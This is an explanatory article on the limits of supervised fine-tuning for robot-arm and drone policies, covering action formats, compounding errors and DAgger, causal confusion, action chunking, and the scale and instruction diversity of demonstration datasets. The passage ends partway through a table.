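# The limits of supervised fine-tuning for robot and drone policies

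## Training a robot or drone policy on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning is a common way to teach a robot or drone to follow spoken or written instructions. A person performs a task with the machine many times, usually by controlling it remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records the camera images, the machine's movements and the instruction. Each recording is called a demonstration. Engineers then take a neural network already trained on images and text and train it further until it outputs roughly the action the person took in each recorded situation. The resulting network, called a policy, takes the machine's sensor readings and an instruction as input and outputs the machine's next action.

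Behaviour cloning is the older name for copying a demonstrator by supervised learning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a broader term for any further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples, including the training of chatbots. For robots, the labels are the demonstrator's actions, so SFT is behaviour cloning that starts from a pretrained model. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used this method in *π0* to train robots to fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes. Researchers disagree about how much more the method can achieve, and the answer depends on details of the training.

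### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a model pretrained on images and text, take in camera images and an instruction, and output motor commands. OpenVLA, a widely used example for robot arms, is an open-source model with seven billion parameters (adjustable weights). It has three parts (*OpenVLA*, 2024). A vision encoder turns the camera image into a list of vectors, a small projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model outputs the action. Each action consists of seven numbers, of which three control the gripper's position, three control its orientation, and one opens or closes it. The model repeats this process about six times a second on a consumer graphics card, using a new image each time.

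A drone policy can output fewer numbers per step than a robot-arm policy. In *Towards Precise Intent-Aligned VLA Aerial Navigation via Expert-Guided GRPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give their policy the current camera image, the first image of the flight, the drone's position and heading, and the instruction. At each step, the policy outputs the change in position along three axes and the change in heading (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δψ). They started from a robot-arm model and masked the outputs a drone doesn't need.

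One of their test manoeuvres, S-shaped bypassing, requires the drone to pass left of one object and right of the next. Suppose the objects are two posts and the instruction also tells the drone to slow down near a person. None of the four output numbers represents "left of the post" or "near a person". The policy has to produce the route as a long series of small displacements, and it slows the drone by making them smaller.

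### From a recorded flight to a weight update

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UAV-Flow Colosseo*, collected the drone dataset that Chen and colleagues later used. Their procedure shows how a recording of the flight between the posts would be processed. Certified pilots, each with more than 800 hours of experience, flew using only the view from the drone's camera, so that the recorded images matched what the policy would later receive. The drone stored video and a flight log accurate to centimetres. Software then used timestamps to match video frames to positions and orientations, converted the positions to be relative to the start of the flight, and kept five frames per second. Annotators discarded clips with ambiguous flying and wrote an instruction for each remaining clip, and a language model supplied rewordings of these instructions.

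A ten-second flight past the posts would produce about fifty frames. Each frame becomes one training example with three parts: the observation *o* (images and the drone's position), the instruction *I* (the same for the whole flight), and the action *a* (the movement the pilot made next).

In training, the computer draws a batch of examples from the whole dataset *D*, mixed from many flights. The policy π, with weights θ, assigns a probability to the recorded action in each example. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over examples:

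$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,I,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, I)\right]$$

A recorded action adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the policy gave it 0.01. The computer works out how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and draws the next batch. The formula has no term for whether the drone got past the posts, and the policy doesn't fly the drone during training.

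### Action tokens and continuous actions

The formula does not specify how a network should represent an action. OpenVLA represents actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. For each of the seven action dimensions, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training values into 256 equal bins. Excluding the extreme values keeps a few unusually large movements from widening every bin. If this range were two metres for forward displacement in a drone dataset, each bin would cover about eight millimetres. Each bin number becomes a token, and these tokens replace the 256 least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary. The log-probability of an action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and training is ordinary next-token prediction with the loss computed only on the action tokens.

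This is convenient because the language model needs no new parts, but it has drawbacks. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) points out that rounding to bins can lose fine detail. It also reports that OpenVLA, which produces tokens one after another, took a third of a second per action on the hardware used. *MolmoAct* (2025) notes that neighbouring bins represent nearly the same movement, but their vocabulary entries start out unrelated. The loss does not correct this, because probability placed on a neighbouring bin lowers it no more than probability placed on a distant one. Some later models keep tokens but compress them. The survey *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one such scheme, FAST+, which applies a mathematical transform to the actions and packs the result into a few tokens.

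The alternative is to output continuous numbers. The simplest version is regression, in which a small added network produces the action directly and training minimises the average absolute difference between that action and the recorded one (the L1 loss). Regression works poorly where demonstrators disagree. Suppose the instruction says only "pass the post", and half the pilots swerve one metre left and half one metre right. Every output between those two has the same expected L1 loss, including flying straight at the post.

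Flow matching avoids this by learning a whole distribution of actions. In the notation of *Qwen-VLA* (2026), training takes a recorded sequence of actions Y₀ and a sample of random noise Y₁, and blends them in a random proportion τ:

$$Y_\tau = (1-\tau)\,Y_0 + \tau\,Y_1$$

The network receives the blend, the images and the instruction, and is trained to predict the difference Y₁ − Y₀ with a squared-error loss. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards, in a few steps, to a clean sequence of actions. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the policy may go left in one run and right in another instead of averaging the two. These models usually produce a chunk of actions at once; π0, by Black and colleagues, outputs fifty. The squared error is a substitute for the log-likelihood in the SFT formula, and Qwen-VLA's developers had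 to add controlled noise to the denoising steps before they could calculate the probability of an action.

The choice of format matters less in practice than one would expect from these arguments. Kim and colleagues compared formats on the same base model in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Continuous actions worked better than tokens, but L1 regression did about as well as diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, and trained faster. Regression may have done well because the LIBERO demonstrators seldom disagree in the way the pilots at the post do. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both OpenVLA and π0 on drone flights and found that π0, the flow-matching model, was weaker at exact distances and angles, though the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the format. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes the more recent π0.6 model, which trains on tokens and flow matching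 together. In every case, the training target is the action the demonstrator took.

### Three stages under two names

Researchers differ in what they mean by "pretraining" and "fine-tuning", and people can easily blame one stage of training for a fault that came from another.

Image-and-text pretraining involves no robot. The network learns to predict text that goes with images, mostly from the internet, which gives it some grasp of what a post or a person looks like. It then learns to imitate demonstrations in large, mixed robot datasets. OpenVLA trained on 970,000 demonstrations pooled from datasets covering many types of robot, and π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one robot or one task, with far less data. Kim and colleagues used 500 demonstrations for each group of ten simulated tasks. Black and colleagues needed five hours of data for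 their simplest tasks and a hundred or more for the hardest.

Papers name the middle stages of training inconsistently. *OpenVLA* describes the run on 970,000 demonstrations as fine-tuning because it starts from an image-and-text model, while Kim and colleagues call the same run pretraining because their own fine-tuning follows it. Others, including *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, use "post-training" for whatever comes last. *Physical AI* divides post-training into supervised and reinforcement-learning types.

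Imitation on mixed robot data and fine-tuning on one task use the same kind of loss on different data. The loss penalizes the network for departing from the recorded action in a recorded situation. Black and colleagues want the mixed data to be broad, with mistakes and recoveries in it, and the later data to show one fluent way of doing the task. An objection to narrow data therefore applies more strongly to the final fine-tuning, while an objection to the loss applies to both stages. Most of the limits that critics attribute to SFT apply to both stages to some degree.

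Qwen-VLA, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in May 2026, is a good example of a current recipe. It joins an image-and-text model of about four billion parameters to a flow-matching action decoder of 1.15 billion, and one model serves for robot arms, humanoid robots and indoor navigation. A line of text before each instruction names the robot and its control frequency. Training then goes through four steps:

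1. The decoder learns to produce actions from text alone, with the image-and-text model frozen and all images withheld. The developers feared that with images present it would lean on visual cues and neglect the words. On one simulated benchmark this step raised the success rate after SFT from 60.9% to 71.1%.
2. Both parts train together on a large mixture. Robot-arm demonstrations make up 74.2% of it, navigation 7.5%, and first-person recordings of human hands 6%. The remainder is synthetic robot data and image-and-text material.
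3. SFT follows on selected demonstrations. One branch covers many simulated tasks at once, and a separate branch uses teleoperated recordings from a real two-armed robot.
4. The simulation branch goes on to reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the policy makes its own attempts (rollouts), each attempt gets a score, and actions that led to better scores become more likely. Here the score was simply whether the task succeeded.

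The first three steps train the decoder with the same flow-matching loss. Only the last step accounts for what happens when the policy acts.

### What SFT does well

In Qwen-VLA's own tests, SFT produced most of the improvement after pretraining, raising success rates on five simulated test sets by 6.5 to 22 percentage points. Reinforcement fine-tuning then added 2.9 points in the simulator where it took place and less than one point on the other four. This is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the team deliberately confined the reinforcement stage to one simulator and started it from a policy that already succeeded 97.8% of the time on LIBERO. But the SFT gains do show how much imitation alone can improve a policy when the test tasks resemble the demonstrations.

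SFT is also stable and easy to run. Each example has a definite target that stays the same as the policy changes, so training resembles any other supervised learning on a fixed dataset. It doesn't require a simulator or risk crashing drones. It also doesn't require anyone to write a reward, which is a rule that scores behaviour. For the flight between the posts, writing a reward would mean defining what counts as slow enough and what counts as near.

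Methods that do use rewards rely on SFT for their starting policy. They learn from the difference between better and worse attempts, but a drone with an untrained policy would almost never weave between two posts by accident, so its attempts would differ little in quality. Chen and colleagues hold that the quality of the initial policy determines both how stable later training is and how good the result can get, so they begin with SFT.

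### The case against SFT

Chen and colleagues nevertheless give three reasons not to rely on supervised fine-tuning. These are worth considering separately because the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Demonstrations cover few situations and few instructions. Skilled flying is expensive to record, and Chen and colleagues list S-shaped bypassing among the skills that their training instructions rarely cover. A policy's training data may include hundreds of commands to pass a single object but hardly any to pass two on opposite sides.

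Another proposed limit of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that policies trained on demonstrations do not reliably generalize to conditions missing from the training data, such as a new object or starting position. These conditions are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that larger SFT datasets bring diminishing returns and "cannot generalize" to OOD conditions. This is too strong as a universal claim, because Qwen-VLA's policy for the real two-armed robot, which had no reinforcement stage, succeeded in most of its trials with unfamiliar colours and backgrounds. The weaker claim, that such policies do not generalize reliably, is the one that needs testing.

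The remaining premise is that the loss does not mark which features of the behaviour matter. Chen and colleagues describe "weak supervision for nuanced and complicated human intents", where intent covers everything the person wants from the flight: the goal, the route, the manner, the limits and what goes unsaid. Suppose the pilot slows down for a person in five of the fifty frames of the flight between the posts. A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 in the forty-five ordinary frames and 0.1 in the five slow ones has an average loss of about 0.33. A policy that gives it 0.7 throughout has a loss of about 0.36, so the policy that mostly fails to slow down scores better. The loss gives those five frames no more weight than the others. This does not rule out SFT teaching caution, because with enough data and a large enough network the loss would keep falling until the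 policy slowed down as well.

More demonstrations would ease the shortage of data but might not fix the other two complaints, and a policy could generalise perfectly to new places while still treating the person as a detail. Chen and colleagues use these complaints to argue for their own reward-based method, which they then test on drones, and they rely on citations to earlier work for the claims about cost and generalisation. A policy can also end up outside its training data without a new place or instruction, because its own small errors can carry the drone to positions from which no pilot flew in the demonstrations.

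## Small errors that lead the robot into unfamiliar situations

Suppose a drone flies between the two posts in the same yard and the same light as in the pilots' demonstrations. At one frame, the policy moves it slightly too far right. The next camera image shows the post from an angle that few recordings contain, so the policy's next output is less reliable and the drone drifts further. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this loop, in which a mistake becomes part of the next input and the demonstrations gave the learner no examples of how to recover.

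Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters in use. Here the policy causes the shift, because its actions determine what the camera records next. Changes in the environment are a separate cause. If someone repaints the posts, the images differ from the training data from the first frame, before the policy has made any mistake, and they would differ even if a human pilot were flying.

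Engineers can tell whether a policy is failing because its environment changed or because of its own mistakes by measuring its error on demonstrations kept out of training. If the policy poorly predicts the actions of a pilot flying past the repainted posts, the change in the environment is hurting its predictions. If it predicts a pilot's actions well but still crashes when it flies alone, its own mistakes are the more likely cause. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes this second problem in a driving game. The learned controller had plenty of data, and its error on unseen demonstrations was close to its training error, yet it kept driving off the road.

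### How errors add up over a flight

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this feedback can grow with the square of the length of the task. The argument is short. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations the demonstrator visits. Let each of the T steps cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Until its first mistake, the policy is in exactly the situations the demonstrator would be in, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After a mistake at step t, the worst that can happen is that the policy pays the full cost at that step and all later ones, which is T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

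$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

where π* is the demonstrator. This sum assumes the same error rate at every step. If ε is only an average, the errors could all fall at the start of the task, where each one can spoil all T steps, and the bound becomes T²ε. That is the form in which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. They add that nobody can improve the bound in general, because there are problems in which the cost really does grow this way.

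If a policy has a chance ε = 0.01 of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, the chance that it is still on course after t steps is 0.99 to the power t. Over T steps, the expected number of steps off course is T minus the sum of those chances. The ten-second flight between the posts takes fifty steps.

| Steps | Flight time | Steps off course if it recovers at once | Steps off course if it never recovers |
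|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 s | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 20 s | 1 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 40 s | 2 | 114.3 |

Doubling the flight from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the time off course by 3.4, close to the factor of four expected if that time grew with the square of the flight's length. The growth slows on longer flights because most of them have already gone off course. Both policies in the table have the same ε, so their SFT losses on a pilot's recordings may not differ at all.

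Most real policies fall between these two columns. If the drone needed ten steps to get back on course after each mistake, it would spend at most about 5 of 50 steps off course, or 10 of 100, so its time off course would again grow linearly with the length of the task. Bagnell therefore suggests reading T as the time over which one mistake can still do damage, which may be much shorter than the task.

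Ross and colleagues also found the effect in practice. A person steered a kart in the game Super Tux Kart on a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. When a linear controller trained on the person's steering drove the kart, it fell off repeatedly, about three or four times a lap by Bagnell's account. More demonstration laps did not help, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy trained on it often got stuck against an obstacle.

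Small errors did much less damage in a third task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time. The policy's previous guess was one of its inputs, but that guess didn't affect the image of the next letter. Plain supervised training got 83.6% of characters right, compared with 85.5% for the method Ross and colleagues proposed. Errors affect a drone's inputs far more, because every movement changes the whole camera image.

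### Labelling the policy's own mistakes

The method is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's actions in the situations that the policy gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and a computer records every situation it meets, including those that its mistakes led to.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations. The policy stays in control, so the expert's answer goes into the dataset without moving the machine.
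4. Engineers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can control some of the steps, because a poor first policy would otherwise waste time in situations that later policies will never reach. In the kart game, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after fifteen. The Mario policy learned to get unstuck because the dataset included times when it had gotten stuck.

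Under certain assumptions, one of the policies that DAgger produces satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could reach on the situations collected over N rounds. The last term does not grow with T. The quantity u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The main assumption is that u is small, which makes the bound linear in T.

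*DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) illustrates u with two walks. On a wide, flat field a wrong step does almost no harm, so u is small. On a narrow ridge the same step may be fatal, and even an expert could not undo it. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for ordinary behaviour cloning. Similarly, u is small for a drone that drifts half a metre in an open yard, but it may be large if the drone drifts that far beside a post.

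The proof also requires a "no-regret" training method, meaning that over many rounds the average loss of the successive policies approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues obtain this property by assuming a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction from a single lowest point. Large neural networks have no such guarantee, although Bagnell reports that the method often works well without it. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

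DAgger is harder to use on a drone than in a game. The drone has to fly into the situations that need labels, and some of those are close to a post or a person. During the flight, the pilot has to keep giving commands that the aircraft does not follow, so the pilot cannot judge a correction by watching its effect, as pilots normally do. Labelling the recording afterwards is safer, but the pilot then has to work out the right displacement and turn for each of the fifty frames. Each round also requires retraining the policy, which takes far longer for a model with billions of parameters than for a linear controller. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also acknowledges that such access to an expert can be too expensive or impossible.

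An expert can label the situations a robot gets into when the labels are simple. Bagnell describes a drone that learned through DAgger to fly between the trees of a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. The policy had to predict only one number, the pilot's sideways speed. Its remaining crashes came largely from a narrow field of view and a lack of memory. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Many developers of current systems avoid the labelling problem by having a person take over the controls when the robot goes wrong.

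### Causal confusion

A policy can also match the demonstrator closely for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning learns which observations predict the expert's action, whether or not they caused it, so giving the policy more information can make it worse.

The standard example is a car whose camera can see a brake light on the dashboard. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) compares two policies trained on the same driving, one that brakes when a pedestrian is ahead and one that brakes when the dashboard light is on. Both fit recordings in which the driver is already braking, because the light is on in those frames. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that relies on the light has no signal to start braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient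 Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a common cause of the driver's braking and the light turning on.

A policy could make a similar mistake on the flight between the posts. Suppose it receives the drone's speed at the previous frame, and the pilot flies slowly near the person for five consecutive frames out of fifty. A policy that always repeats the previous speed would match the pilot on 47 of the 49 frames after the first. It would be wrong only when the pilot slows down and when the pilot speeds up again. Flying on its own, it would start at normal speed and pass the person without slowing.

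Extra demonstrations of the same kind would not remove this correlation, and the policy would still score highly on unseen demonstrations. *GABRIL* (2025) reports a comparable effect in Atari games, where adding an indicator of the previous action to the training images considerably misled the agent. The problem belongs with compounding errors because the policy's own behaviour breaks the correlation. When the policy is in use, the previous speed is its own choice rather than that of a pilot who had the person in view.

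De Haan and colleagues find the true cause by intervening, either by letting the policy act in the environment or by asking the expert. For the drone, a few flights in which a computer changed the speed at random would be enough to separate "the drone was slow" from "a person is near". They found causal confusion in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

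The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how small the errors become when a policy learns from a fixed number of complete demonstrations. They reached a much more favourable result for ordinary behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss in the SFT formula.

In a simplified version of the argument, training chooses among a million candidate policies, the pilot always takes the same action in the same situation, and one candidate matches the pilot exactly. A deterministic candidate that disagrees with the pilot anywhere in the data gives a recorded action probability zero, which makes its logarithmic loss infinite. Training therefore keeps only candidates that match every recorded action. If a candidate would depart from the pilot at least once in 2% of flights, the chance that it matches the pilot throughout 1,000 recorded flights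 is 0.98 to the power 1,000, or about 1.7 in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that training keeps any of them is below 0.2%.

The surviving policy will therefore almost certainly match the pilot's actions from start to finish in at least 98% of flights, whether a flight has 50 steps or 500. If only the flight's success counts, the bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. If each step is scored separately, a departure from the pilot's actions can spoil at most all T steps of the flight, so the expected loss is at most 0.02T, which is linear in T. This is consistent with the older bound because ε, the error rate per frame, is no longer fixed. It falls as T rises, since longer flights supply more frames to learn from.

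The conditions for this result are fairly demanding:

- The range of the total reward must stay limited as the task gets longer. It does when the score is success or failure, and it grows with T when every step counts.
- The set of candidate policies must not become more complex as the task gets longer. One policy that serves for all steps meets this condition, but a separate policy for each step does not.
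- Some candidate must be able to reproduce the demonstrator. The guarantee weakens when none can.
- The strongest version assumes a deterministic demonstrator. With a demonstrator who varies, such as pilots who pass a post on either side, the error falls more slowly as demonstrations accumulate.

Foster and colleagues also show that, for deterministic demonstrators and without further assumptions about the set of policies, methods that query the expert during training cannot in general do better than behaviour cloning, though they may still help in particular problems. The error of behaviour cloning does not always grow with T², although this is a common claim and much of the early case for DAgger relied on it.

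### Why continuous actions are harder

The argument about the million candidates depends on policies that match the pilot exactly. An exact match makes sense for choosing a word or a chess move. A drone's displacement is continuous, so a policy trained on real flights will come close to the pilot's value but almost never equal it.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses a small example to show why a policy with continuous actions may never match its demonstrator exactly. Suppose a learner has to reproduce an unknown curve on the interval from 0 to 1 using n exact samples, and the curve's slope never exceeds one. The learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but its chance of being exactly right at a new point can remain zero. When that happens, every candidate policy departs slightly from the demonstrator at almost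 every step, so what matters is how these small errors change over time.

Their main theorem concerns policies they call simple. The output of such a policy depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and any randomness has the same spread everywhere. They construct control problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to a small value ε_n, yet any simple policy will, in at least one of the problems, incur a cost of at least about

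$$1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a constant factor and a ceiling. The factor 1.05 to the power T is about 11 for 50 steps and 131 for 100. The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded data and a reward without acting.

The machines in these problems are stable both when left alone and when the expert controls them, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert, whose corrections would destabilise the other machine. The difficulty is that the demonstrations do not show which machine the learner has. Sending no commands would be safe on both, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a machine, behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss went badly off course, and even random commands eventually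 did better than all the learned policies.

This is a worst case, and a typical robot arm or drone may not behave this way. But it shows that Foster and colleagues' result does not directly apply to a policy that outputs continuous movements. Dividing the movements into bins, as OpenVLA does, makes an exact match possible again but leaves a rounding error, which would be up to four millimetres per step with the eight-millimetre bins from the earlier example. Simchowitz and colleagues note that such rounding errors can also compound exponentially.

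If the machine is unstable, so that disturbances grow by themselves, there are some problems in which no method can prevent errors from growing exponentially by learning from expert demonstrations alone, however complex the policy. When the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path, plain behaviour cloning does keep the growth of errors under control.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

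One common practice in robot learning, action chunking, deals with part of this problem. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy uses a new image. Engineers have usually justified this on the grounds that large models are slow or that the robot needs to plan ahead. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can also stop errors from compounding.

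Within a chunk, a small error in position cannot affect the next action, because the policy has already chosen it. The error cannot lead the policy into a larger mistake until the chunk ends, and a stable machine settles in the meantime. If the chunks are long enough, the error no longer grows exponentially. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy strayed less than plain behaviour cloning, and carrying out chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further.

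The proof requires a machine that is stable without the policy's feedback. Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms qualify, because the policy only sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. It is less clear that a drone qualifies when its policy outputs displacements from its current position. If a gust pushes the drone twenty centimetres to the side, flying the same displacements keeps it off course by that amount, and the policy can correct the error only after observing the scene again. Chunking also delays reactions. At five steps per second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 1.6 seconds, during which a person could step into the drone's path.

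The other practice is to add noise while the expert is demonstrating. A computer slightly disturbs the commands on their way to the machine, and the expert corrects for the result. The recordings then include situations slightly off the usual path and the actions that lead back to it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from compounding exponentially even when the machine is not stable on its own, provided the expert can stabilise it. The noise can have the same strength in all directions throughout, and the method needs no further input from the expert after the first round of recording.

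They tested this on simulated bodies that learn to run. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged figure that moves in a plane, strong enough noise improved performance about as much as more complicated methods that repeatedly return to the expert. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies performed so badly that the data they collected was less useful. These proofs and simulated benchmarks don't show how much noise a pilot could safely tolerate beside a person, or how much adding noise would improve a large VLA that already uses action chunks.

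### What more demonstrations can repair

More demonstrations of the usual kind lower the policy's error rate on the usual path. Foster and colleagues show that this may be enough to prevent compounding error when actions are discrete and some policy can match the demonstrator, because the trained policy then rarely leaves the path and rarely has to recover.

The kart controller could not reproduce a person's continuous steering exactly, so some error always remained, and another thousand frames from the middle of the track contained no information about the edge. It lacked examples of how to recover. The SFT loss can use such examples without any change, since a recovery is also a situation paired with the right action. The problem is therefore mainly which situations people choose to record. Black and colleagues already include mistakes and recoveries in the broad data for π0, and reinforcement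 fine-tuning reaches similar situations by letting the policy act. Addressing causal confusion also requires specific recordings, in which the misleading cue and the real cause do not always occur together.

Recovery examples still leave out how serious each mistake is. Basic DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so drifting towards a person adds no more to the loss than drifting the same distance into open space. Bagnell describes a variant that replaces the expert's preferred action with an estimate of the total penalty the expert would incur while recovering from each mistake. This variant can require considerably more computation and data, and someone has to be able to specify what should be penalized.

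## How much data there is and which instructions it leaves out

Demonstrations can be scarce because there are too few hours of them or because those hours cover too few places, objects and instructions. More recording fixes a shortage of hours but may do little for coverage. A pilot who passed the same post on the left a thousand times would add almost three hours of flying to a dataset but no new instructions. The shortage of hours has eased a great deal for robot arms since 2024, but drones still have few hours of real flight. Coverage is a problem for both.

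### Hours of robot data

The best-known public collection, Open X-Embodiment, pools dozens of smaller datasets. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) puts it at over a million trajectories from 22 types of robot. Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, find it hard to use because the recordings vary widely in quality and their labels are noisy. They released their own set, ABC-130K, which they describe as the largest open teleoperation dataset. Its 134,806 recordings of an inexpensive two-armed robot last about 95 seconds on average.

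Several other teams published large collections in 2026. *FineART* (2026) describes a smaller teleoperated set in which annotators labelled each step of every task. *MM-ABC* (2026) pools twelve datasets. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses far more data than any of these, but people recorded most of it without a robot, by doing tasks in homes, shops, factories and offices with handheld grippers fitted with cameras.

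| Collection | How people recorded it | Hours | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FineART* | Teleoperation of a two-armed robot | 1,718 | 151 tasks |
| ABC-130K | Teleoperation of a two-armed robot | 3,553 | 195 tasks |
| *MM-ABC* | Pooled robot datasets | 5,166 | 17 types of robot |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, second stage | Mostly robots, some handheld grippers | about 10,000 | Mainly household tasks |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, first stage | Handheld grippers | over 100,000 | Homes, workplaces, outdoors |

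Teleoperation is expensive because it occupies a person and a robot for the whole recording. At 2,000 working hours a year, ABC-130K contains nearly two person-years of continuous motion, and Xiaomi's handheld recordings contain about fifty. The total labour is greater because people also have to reset the scene, repeat failed attempts and label the results. Allshire and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for the robot model used for AgiBot-World, an earlier open dataset of 3,000 hours.

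A single difficult skill can require hundreds of hours of data. For Xiaomi's previous model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) lists 338 hours of teleoperation for taking Lego apart and 400 hours for folding towels. ABC-130K has about 18 hours per task. If its 195 tasks each needed the average of those two figures, the dataset would need about 72,000 hours.

### Hours of drone data

UAV-Flow, the dataset of real flights from Wang and colleagues (2025), has 30,692 trajectories, and its simulated companion set has 10,109. *UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a new policy and automatic scoring, but no flights. Most of the flights cover less than 20 metres. If the average flight lasted ten seconds, like the one between the posts, the real flights would total about 85 hours. Even at thirty seconds each, they would total about 256 hours, a fourteenth of ABC-130K.

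The larger drone collections come from simulators. *OpenFly* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic pipeline and four rendering engines to produce about 100,000 trajectories. CityNav, a set of flights through reconstructed cities, has about 32,000. Yang and colleagues compare eight language-guided drone datasets, and theirs is the only one with real flights. In their comparison, both OpenFly and CityNav use a fixed set of discrete actions and involve flying to a distant goal. A policy trained on them would learn little about how closely to pass a post.

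Real drone flights are harder to collect because few people can fly drones well. Wang and colleagues had certified pilots carry out each instruction from several starting positions. Yang and colleagues mention unsafe flying as one reason for discarding a clip. A drone may also need repairs after hitting something, so it can't always try again as a robot arm usually can after dropping an object.

Safety also affects which flights people are willing to record. To teach a drone to slow down near people, someone has to fly it near them many times, so the manoeuvres where caution matters most are among the hardest to demonstrate in large numbers.

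### Which instructions the recordings contain

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audits the wording of the instructions in five datasets used to train or test VLAs. Four belong to Open X-Embodiment: RT-1 (kitchen commands), BRIDGE (varied household tasks), TacoPlay (unstructured play with objects) and Language Table (moving blocks on a table). The fifth is LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Kim and colleagues used to compare action formats.

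For comparison, they included two robotics datasets with richer language. ALFRED contains step-by-step household instructions, and SCOUT contains transcripts of people directing a robot in conversation. They also included three collections for training chatbots and image-and-text models. The audit had three parts:

1. To measure repetition, they counted distinct sentences and words. They also compressed each dataset's text with gzip, since repetitive text shrinks more, and measured the overlap between randomly chosen commands.
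2. To measure variety of meaning, they used four language encoders to turn the commands into vectors, and counted how many independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation. They also recorded which verbs occurred with which objects.
3. To measure variety of structure, they compared grammatical patterns and looked for negation, conditions, repeated actions and commands with several steps. They labelled the smaller datasets by hand and used software for the larger ones, checking samples of 500 commands.

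| Dataset | Entries | Distinct instructions | Share distinct | Distinct words | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% | 49 | 118 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2% | 74 | 159 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 | 65 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.72% | 79 | 135 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 | 57 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 | 39.4% | 1,631 | 5 |
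| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 | 6 |

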